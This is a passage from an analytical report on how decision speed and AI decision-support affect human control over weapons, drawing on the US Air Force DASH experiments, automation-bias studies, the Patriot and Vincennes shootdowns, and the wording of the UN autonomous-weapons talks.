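For illustration, a radar 20 metres above the sea could detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 27.6 kilometres away, which is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights (4.47 + 2.24). At an illustrative speed of 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, the missile would cover that distance in 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it would take 32 seconds. Both times are upper limits because they assume that the radar detects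 the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon.

The defenders also have to intercept the missile before it reaches the ship. The table shows how far from the ship an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second would meet the missile if an automatic system launched it 5 seconds after detection, and if a crew took 30 seconds to launch it.

| Incoming missile | Launch after 5 seconds | Launch after 30 seconds |
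|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 20 km | 14 km |
| 850 metres a second | 13 km | 1 km |

Against the slower missile, the crew's extra 25 seconds reduce the margin by about 6 kilometres, but the crew still has time for a second attempt if the first interceptor misses. Against the faster missile, the crew has time for only one shot, which meets the target barely a second after launch. Many interceptors could not arm and steer that soon, and even after a hit, debris could strike the ship. The automatic system's first interceptor meets the faster missile 13 kilometres from the ship, which leaves time for another attempt.

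The defender's operational speed therefore matters more when the missile flies faster. If the missile's speed nearly triples, a 25-second human delay that was only an inconvenience will probably result in a loss.

### When movement takes most of the time

In another hypothetical case, analysts take 5 minutes to identify a target on land and choose a weapon, and moving the weapon into position and flying it to the target takes another 15, so the full cycle takes 20 minutes. If software cuts the analysis to 5 seconds, that step becomes sixty times faster, but the full cycle still takes 15 minutes and 5 seconds, which is only about 1.3 times faster.

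Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and someone makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here *p* is a quarter and *s* is 60. Even with instant analysis the answer would only be 1.33, because three-quarters of the cycle is still movement.

A small gain, such as cutting the cycle from 20 minutes to 15, can still decide a particular strike. If a mobile missile launcher drives away 17 minutes after the force detects it, a strike at 15 minutes hits it and a strike at 20 minutes misses. Both miss if the launcher leaves after 12 minutes, and both hit if it stays for half an hour. The value of saving five minutes therefore depends on how long targets stay put, which the other side can change once it realises what is happening.

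A force can also avoid the bottleneck by sending a loitering munition to the area before anyone has found a target. Suppose the munition is 5 kilometres from the target when a sensor detects it. At 50 metres a second, the munition arrives in 100 seconds. With 5 minutes of human analysis, the time from detection to impact is 6 minutes and 40 seconds. With 5 seconds of machine analysis, it is 1 minute and 45 seconds, nearly four times faster. The same software barely helped the first force, but it helps this one much more because human analysis is now the slowest part of the cycle.

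The Harpy loitering munition is launched before it has found a target, so the slow flight to the search area is already over when its search succeeds. The drawback is that the last human decision, the decision to launch, also comes earlier.

### The delay in a control link

Remote control adds a delay. Pilots often fly drones through communications satellites, and a satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits at about 36,000 kilometres. A signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres up to it and back down, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. The video has to reach the pilot and the pilot's command has to reach the drone, so the signals spend about half a second in transit. Compressing the video and routing the signals add more delay.

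A delay in the remote pilot's control hardly matters for watching a road, but it matters a great deal in a close fight between aircraft. If the total delay is one second and the opponent turns at 9 g (nine times the acceleration of gravity, and about the limit for a pilot), the opponent will be some 44 metres from where it would have been had it flown straight. That is roughly three times the length of an F-16 fighter. The error grows with the square of the delay, so a delay of two seconds would make it about 177 metres. The remote pilot can try to anticipate the turn, but the shot will miss if the opponent reverses it.

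Software aboard the drone removes the satellite link from the decision cycle. At first this only puts the drone on a par with an aircraft flown from the cockpit. The software may later react faster than a pilot, and it keeps working if jamming cuts the connection.

The speed advantage of flying an aircraft without a remote link shrinks as the distance between opponents grows. If two aircraft fire missiles at each other from 50 kilometres apart and the missiles take about 50 seconds to arrive, a one-second delay is a small part of the fight. People can also keep control of targeting when software flies the aircraft. A commander on the ground could choose which aircraft to attack and leave the manoeuvring and the timing of the shot to the software, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

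### What the US Air Force measured

Worked examples show where speed could matter, but not how much faster real staffs become. The most detailed public numbers on that come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments tested decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. The systems were for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

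The Air Force ran the experiments and reported the results. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on the operators' performance and workload in the second experiment and took part in the others. The published figures come from press releases and from officers responsible for the programme, so they are the sponsor's own account of the programme's success.

The first experiment, in April 2025, tested software that suggests which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield. American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario by conventional means and then a similar one with the AI tools. Breaking Defense reported that, in the Air Force's initial analysis, the staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and machine errors were about as common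 as human ones. Because the AI run came second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

The second experiment, in July, covered choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Seven software teams, six from companies and one from the military, watched crews work unaided and then had two weeks to build tools for them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the machines gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced thirty times as many options as the human-only teams.

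Estimates of how much faster the AI tools were than human staff range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Major General Robert Claude said that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in plans per second. The time to produce a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, and the rest of the difference comes from the larger number of plans. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a figure of sixteen-fold, and an operator put the unaided time at about 10 minutes. The figures are probably based on different measurements, and Ohlund's is the more cautious one to use.

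Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude described subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. The number of plans also creates a bottleneck. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for one problem. The software ranked its suggestions, but an officer who reads only the first few is relying on the ranking to be right.

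In the third experiment, in September, software drew up whole plans of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable, while the machines took less than a minute and the best of them reached 97%. The official figures don't quite agree, because Ohlund claimed "up to 90%" but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%.

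The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for typical human performance. Ohlund described other reasons for the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training, put them under stress and handed them about 20 pages to absorb beforehand. Most of the operators knew air operations, and some had no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reworked the briefing material so that its software could read it. A staff planning a familiar mission with familiar data would presumably do better than 48%.

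Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Amdahl's law applies here too. The steps surely don't all take equally long, but as a rough illustration, if they did, making one of them twenty times faster would speed up the whole process by less than 10%.

In May 2026 the Air Force tried combining the tools for all three functions. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, described the result in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). A week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the software they completed five or six in that time. That is much less than a 400-fold gain, as one would expect when people still have to take part in the work. The figures are also one officer's recollection after a week's practice.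 Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends matched the earlier experiments.

The gains are large enough that I would not put them all down to practice or favourable test conditions.

In every case, though, a person still made the final decision. A force can therefore get much of the available speed from decision-support systems alone, at least in planning that takes minutes. Missile defence is different because human approval takes up too much of the available time.

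Faster advice can also make people worse at noticing that it is wrong. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), 17 operators searched for targets in a virtual-reality drone task with an AI assistant that was either fast and less accurate or slow and accurate. When the assistant misled them, operators were right 50.2% of the time with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one. Groups of eight did better, at 74.1% with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. The study is small, and it can't show how much of the difference came from speed because the fast assistant was also less accurate. The result fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation, since operators with the fast assistant seem to have accepted its advice before forming their own view.

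Ohlund himself has begun to play down reaction time. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH experiment, he says that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time" and describes ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The account gives no figures for speed.

### Using speed to gain time

The pressure that faster machines put on human decisions varies with the threat. Many writers assume that such machines leave people less time to think. *Autonomous Systems and the Speed of Battle* (Biletskyi, Tyshchuk and Mandziuk, 2026) calls this "decision-time compression" and applies it to uncrewed vessels. An uncrewed boat whose highest point is 2 metres above the water would cross a ship's radar horizon about 24 kilometres away and, at 40 knots, take about 20 minutes to reach the ship. The warning might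 be far shorter because a small boat is hard to pick out among waves, in which case better detection would give the crew more time.

Horowitz and colleagues make the same point about nuclear crises. They warn that pressure to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, but argue that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time by processing information and passing on orders faster. If warning of an attack arrives 30 minutes before the missiles do, software that helps confirm the warning sooner could leave a president more of that time to decide whether to believe it.

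Detecting the threat earlier can help even more than processing the data faster. If the radar from the missile-defence example were on an aircraft at 8,000 metres, the same formula would give a horizon of about 378 kilometres. The faster missile would need more than seven minutes to cover that distance, compared with 32 seconds from the ship's horizon. The radar might not be powerful enough to spot such a small object at that range, and the enemy might fire from closer in. But even a fraction of the extra distance would give a crew time to check what they were looking at.

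The time that automation saves may not go to human decisions. A commander who fears losing quickly may use every second saved to strike sooner. The ship's crew face a similar choice on a smaller scale. If software cuts their response from 30 seconds to 5, the captain can launch at once or give an officer the other 25 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the officer takes all 25 seconds, the interceptor will still meet the slower missile 14 kilometres out, but the faster missile would get within about a kilometre of the ship.

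## What it means for human control to decrease

Human control over a weapon has several components, and a military can give up one while keeping another. For example, giving an officer 25 seconds to decide whether to fire increases human control only if the officer can learn something in that time. If the officer's screen shows only the computer's label for the incoming object, the wait mostly adds delay. The claim that autonomous weapons reduce human control is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which component they reduce.

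### The components of control

People control a weapon by deciding what class of target it may attack and limiting where and for how long it may do so. A person may also have to approve each engagement, or be able to abort one. Control also depends on whether these people have enough information and time to use their powers well. The table compares three cases from earlier in the report.

| | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Radar-homing missile | Officer approving software's targets in seconds |
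|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the target class** | The crew, by choosing the mode | The pilot | Commanders and programmers |
| **Who limits area and duration** | The crew, within the gun's short range | The pilot, by choosing where to fire | Commanders |
| **Who approves each engagement** | Nobody | The pilot | The officer |
| **Who can abort** | The crew | Nobody after launch | The officer, before launch |
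| **Information and time to judge** | A few seconds during the attack | More time, but only before launch | A few seconds, with evidence the software has selected |

Under the Pentagon's definitions, Phalanx is autonomous and the missile is semi-autonomous, but people have more control over the missile only in choosing its target. A crew can switch Phalanx off, but nobody can call back the missile, even if the pilot learns a moment after firing that the radar is on the roof of a school.

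Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. An operator who does not know this has lost control over individual engagements, but may still have confined the weapon to a few square kilometres of open sea, where almost anything it finds will be a warship.

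No formula combines the components of human control into one score, because how much each one matters depends on the weapon. An abort switch is much more useful on an uncrewed boat that takes 20 minutes to reach its target than on a gun that fires 50 rounds a second.

Control can also move from one person to another without disappearing. When programmers write a target class into software, they take over a choice that a gunner used to make during the battle. A government might gain control over its forces this way, since software does not panic or disobey. The government would then depend on its officials having foreseen, months earlier, the situations the weapon would meet.

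### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. Control is effective if the person would notice and stop an error. An officer who must approve every strike has full formal control, but may have almost no effective control if approval has become routine.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs: the share of mistaken attacks the reviewer stops, and the share of correct attacks the reviewer stops by mistake. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 2 of the 10 has stopped a fifth of the errors, even though a person approved every strike that went ahead. Rejecting all 100 would stop every error but make the weapon useless, because it would also stop the 90 correct attacks.

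To stop an error, a person needs information that does not contain the same error. If software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and shows the officer a cropped picture labelled "launcher", the officer has little to check the label against. A second sensor or a call to someone nearby would help more than ten more seconds with the picture. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

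### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The difference between formal and effective control led to deaths in the Iraq war of 2003. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the air. Its crew can approve each launch or let it fire automatically. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, killing three people.

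On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe signal, a coded message that a friendly aircraft should answer with a coded reply. They received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had formal control, since they decided whether to launch. In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry explained why this control did not prevent the accident. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. The board thought that if the crew had waited,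 the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The computer's criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, so anything on the screen was very unlikely to be an anti-radiation missile. A crew who knew this could have doubted the computer's label without finding any fault in the radar data.

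The same problem affects much more accurate systems. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, according to the Defense Science Board's 2005 summary on Patriot, and the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a system correctly labels every missile and mistakes only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew told only that the system was right 99.99% of the time would be badly misled about how far to trust a warning.

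On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew received an order to bring their launchers to "ready", which was meant as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The people involved still controlled the mode and the launchers' status, but they do not seem to have realised that the combination would allow the battery to fire.

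Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because units habitually used the automated settings. That seems fairer than blaming the operators' psychology alone, since they were following training that would have made sense against a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, but saving the Tornado's crew would also have required better-informed operators.

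### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or acting on signs that it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

More reliable software can make automation bias worse, because an operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments that found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

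Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on AI with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a few features of its shape. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

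They changed their answers 23% of the time. Among people who received AI advice, those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to do so. The estimated probability was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

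The adviser's description also affected how often participants followed its advice. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than a human still in training. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which is worrying because a reviewer under pressure has the least opportunity to check the advice.

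The experiment measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Someone who corrects a wrong answer after good advice has used the aid properly, so the results show who relies on AI more but don't directly show who relies on it too much. The differences between groups were also fairly small, and the answers had no life-or-death consequences.

A follow-up study came closer to measuring the bias itself. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to the AI's wrong answer in one of the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

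Cadets made this error in 3.9% of their trials and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. For trials in which the AI was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences estimates the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

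Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. They seem to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it, since the number of trials analysed almost exactly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and were much better at the task in practice. The experiment could not test errors of omission.

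The study also had everyone commit to an answer before hearing the AI's. In a targeting system, the software usually makes its suggestion first, and a reviewer who has not yet formed a view has less basis for rejecting a wrong one. I expect more automation bias there than these results show, although real reviewers may have more than ten seconds to decide and colleagues to ask.

### When people misread correct data

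Having more people in control would not have prevented USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew concluded that the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

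The USS Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, but people made the decision to fire on Iran Air Flight 655. According to the US Navy's investigation, the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the incident.

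Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy's account supports only the narrower claim that the system recorded correct data from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was civilian. The system did not identify it as an airliner, so the crew misread the data rather than rejecting a correct identification.

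The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado trusted their computer too much, and the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little, so a general instruction to trust or distrust machines would have helped one crew and harmed the other. A reviewer needs a way to tell whether to trust the computer in a particular case, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he recognized a warning of American missiles as false.

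People can also make fatal decisions without any machine misleading them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding an American platoon during a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but he still opposes letting it decide whom to shoot.

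These cases show that a fair comparison would judge machines against how people actually perform under stress, not against an ideal commander with plenty of time. They are not evidence that machines would do better, because people tend to remember disasters and nobody counts the mistaken attacks that crews decided against.

### Gaza and Minab

The best-known dispute over formal control concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

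At that rate, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. In so short a review, an officer could catch an obvious mistake, such as a woman's name, but could not establish whether a man belonged to an armed group. If the account is right, the officers had formal control over each strike but very little effective control.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

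Outside experts disagree too. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, citing a later investigation by the *Washington Post*. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence in an identification that Israeli commanders required before allowing a strike.

If that is right, the commanders who set the threshold held much of the control. That would make the strikes more deliberate, but not necessarily more accurate. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of misidentification has in effect accepted that about one in ten people identified at that level will be the wrong person. Low thresholds and short reviews could also have occurred together, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

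Even less is known about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike happened during the American campaign, in which American forces used AI extensively. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military's Maven system reportedly got targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. That does not establish that Maven or any other AI put the school on a target list, or that a slower process would have kept it off. An outdated database, an analyst's mistake or a software error could each have led to the same strike.

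### Setting limits in advance

If reviewers have so little time, people may control a weapon better by deciding carefully beforehand what it can do. Governments discussing these weapons at the UN accept this to some extent. Their expert group's 2023 report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called for limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on how long and over what area it can operate.

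A simple model shows how much such limits can achieve. Suppose that in every 100 square kilometres an object that the weapon would wrongly attack appears on average once every five hours, independently of the others. The probability that at least one appears while the weapon is searching is

1 − e^(−rate × area × time).

For a search of 100 square kilometres lasting an hour, the exponent is −0.2 and the probability is about 18%. If the commander limits the search to 10 square kilometres and ten minutes, the probability falls to about 0.3%. This reduction doesn't require anyone to supervise the weapon, so the limits still work if an enemy jams the control link.

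Limiting where autonomous weapons are used also helps. Ramos accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature. These include warships, which are military wherever they go, but not houses, which become military targets only because of how someone is using them and may stop being targets while the weapon is on its way.

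The main objection is that circumstances can change after launch in ways that the people who set the limits did not anticipate. A warship may surrender, a column of refugees may enter the area, or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire. A weapon that checks only an object's type and location will attack anyway. In the model, the refugees would make the rate jump, and the calculation that justified the launch would no longer apply.

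An operator who can abort the attack could respond to such changes if somebody notices them and the link still works. But militaries often want autonomy because they expect to lose the link. Without a link, a short time limit is the most dependable protection, because less can change in that time. Artillery crews accept a similar risk because they cannot recall a shell after firing it, but a shell usually lands within a couple of minutes.

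Strict time limits reduce what the weapon can do. A loitering munition is useful partly because it can wait hours for a hidden radar to switch on, and one limited to ten minutes would often miss the radar. Directive 3000.09 leaves the time limit to the commander and sets no maximum. The same rule therefore allows strong or weak control in advance, depending on how long the commander lets the weapon search.

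### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

Governments and campaigners use two competing phrases to express their disagreement about these components. One is "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 popularised in 2013 and campaigners for a treaty still use. It implies a minimum standard, since someone who only presses a button when a light comes on does not meaningfully control the weapon.

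"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. In a 2015 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested it should mean that people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They would need enough information to judge whether an attack was lawful, and the weapon would have to be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained. This definition does not require anyone to approve each target or to be able to abort an attack.

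The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Directive 3000.09. American diplomats explained in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks that no single level suits every weapon or situation, and that some functions may be better left to a computer. In their view, people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

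"Meaningful human control" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, while "appropriate human judgment" lets the requirement vary. Control and judgment also differ. A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has used judgment but kept little control. A drone pilot who can stop an attack at any time but sees only a blurred picture has control but little basis for judgment.

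The phrases could still lead to the same policy in many cases. Both would probably allow Phalanx to defend a warship at sea. They would be more likely to differ over a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles on land for several hours, and neither phrase includes a time limit.

### The wording in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts decides by consensus, so one government can block a text.

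GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American phrase with "control" from the campaigners'. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the text to put "human" before both nouns. It also urged delegates to keep the provisions that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters and that people could deactivate the weapon.

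The report that the group adopted on the night of 4 September 2026 reordered an earlier phrase to read "control and human judgment". "Human" now describes only "judgment", so a reader could take the phrase to allow control by a machine. According to a UN transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the rest of the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

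Governments disagree on what the phrase requires. Just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that it created no new legal standard and should not require constant direct human control, according to an automatically generated UN transcript. She added that one provision did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. On this reading, a government could meet the requirement entirely through limits set in advance. At a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate called human control important but said each state should decide what form it takes.

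The United States wanted flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

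Those deletions may matter more than the word order. In August the ICRC (2026) had linked the four requirements to a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding where to use it or for how long. The adopted text keeps some of this idea, since the group's chair said that the text's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

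The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A binding protocol remains possible, but the convention works by consensus, so any of those three governments could still block one.

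## Whether speed forces militaries to give up human control

The UN talks have so far left each government to decide how much control to keep over its weapons. Some analysts doubt that governments really have a choice, because they expect the need for speed to push people out of the decision whatever anyone prefers. Altmann and Sauer predicted in 2017 that for future unmanned systems "operational speed will reign supreme, regardless of the domain". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

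1. The side that completes its decision cycle faster wins.
2. Human approval is the slowest step in that cycle.
3. A rival will remove human approval from its own cycle.
4. Every serious military must therefore remove it as well.

The argument that speed forces militaries to give up human control also assumes that being slower would be worse for a military than attacking without human approval. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that militaries must stop requiring approval for each attack. They could still limit where, when and against what their weapons operate.

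### Whether the faster side wins

Paul Scharre's 2020 article for Wired begins with a soldier who survives a firefight by shooting a split second sooner than the enemy. The example suits a close-range fight that the first hit decides, but it is a poor guide to a war that lasts for years.

How much speed a force needs also depends on the threat it faces. A ship defending itself against a missile has to be fast enough to intercept it, and once the crew can do that comfortably, more speed adds little. When two swarms of armed drones fight each other, no fixed speed is enough, because each swarm needs to be faster than the other. If one side cuts its reaction time from two seconds to one, the other has to get below one second to regain the lead.

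The premise is most plausible for fights between swarms, but militaries have very little experience of them. Even there, Scharre, quoted by Altmann and Sauer, expects the winner to need better coordination as well as faster reactions. A swarm that reacts quickly but badly could shoot at its own side faster than anyone could stop it. Altmann and Sauer list this risk as a reason for militaries to keep people involved.

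The war in Ukraine is mixed evidence that speed forces militaries to give up human control. Both armies have used drones to cut the time between spotting a target and striking it, often to minutes, but by the end of 2025 this had not given either a quick victory. That may only mean that each kept up with the other. An army that had stayed slow might well have lost, which would be enough to support the argument.

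### How many supervisors a fast fight needs

Simple arithmetic shows when human approval is too slow. The minimum number of supervisors is

number of targets × review time per target ÷ time available.

Suppose a ship's defences have to deal with 30 targets in 60 seconds, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. The reviews add up to 600 seconds, so the ship needs ten supervisors. A single supervisor would have 2 seconds per target and could press a button in that time but hardly read the screen.

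A destroyer with a crew of about 300 could find ten supervisors, but keeping ten on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 30 people, or a tenth of the crew, for an attack that might never come. Ten is also a minimum, because it assumes that a new target appears every two seconds. If all 30 targets appear at once, the supervisors finish reviewing the first ten after 20 seconds, the next ten after 40 and the last ten after 60. If the ship must engage each target within 30 seconds of detecting it, only the first ten reviews finish in time, and the ship would need 30 supervisors on duty at once.

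A military can review more targets by paying for more supervisors, but extra supervisors don't help when reviewing a single target takes longer than the time available to respond. If a missile leaves 5 seconds to respond, nobody can complete a 20-second review. Unless the ship under attack can detect the missile earlier, its crew has to shorten the review until it provides little human control, let the machine fire without review, or accept the hit.

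Attacking forces will more often face the staffing problem. Suppose 1,000 drones are searching an area and each finds a possible target once every ten minutes on average. That makes 100 possible targets a minute, so if each review took 20 seconds, the force would need at least 34 reviewers. Each reviewer would supervise about 29 drones, whereas a remotely controlled attack drone needs at least one pilot. The force could have a person approve every strike and still use far fewer people than it does now.

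A force can also reduce the number of reviews by approving targets in groups. If the 30 targets are vehicles in three formations, one supervisor can spend 20 seconds on each formation, and the weapons remain semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But a formation can break up after it is approved. Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

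Alternatively, software could refer only doubtful targets to a person. If it refers 3 of the 30, one supervisor again has 20 seconds for each. The other 27 attacks go ahead without approval, including any against targets that the software has identified wrongly but with high confidence.

Navies deal with attacks too fast for human approval by switching a weapon's mode. As Horowitz told Schneider, the operator of a Phalanx gun can turn on its automatic mode when too many missiles are coming in. The crew can go back to approving fire once it can keep up again. A military that needs automatic fire for two minutes doesn't necessarily need it for the rest of the war or for its other weapons.

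### Speed without the loss, and the loss without speed

If speed forced people out of the decision, the two changes would normally occur together. Several familiar systems have one without the other.

| | Faster decision cycle | A person approves each target | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx in automatic mode** | Yes | No | Too little time |
| **Decision-support software** | Yes | Yes | Enough time for a person to decide |
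| **Sea mine** | No | No | Nobody is present when a ship arrives |
| **Attack drone that guides itself after jamming** | Hardly | Usually, before the link fails | The pilot can no longer reach the drone |

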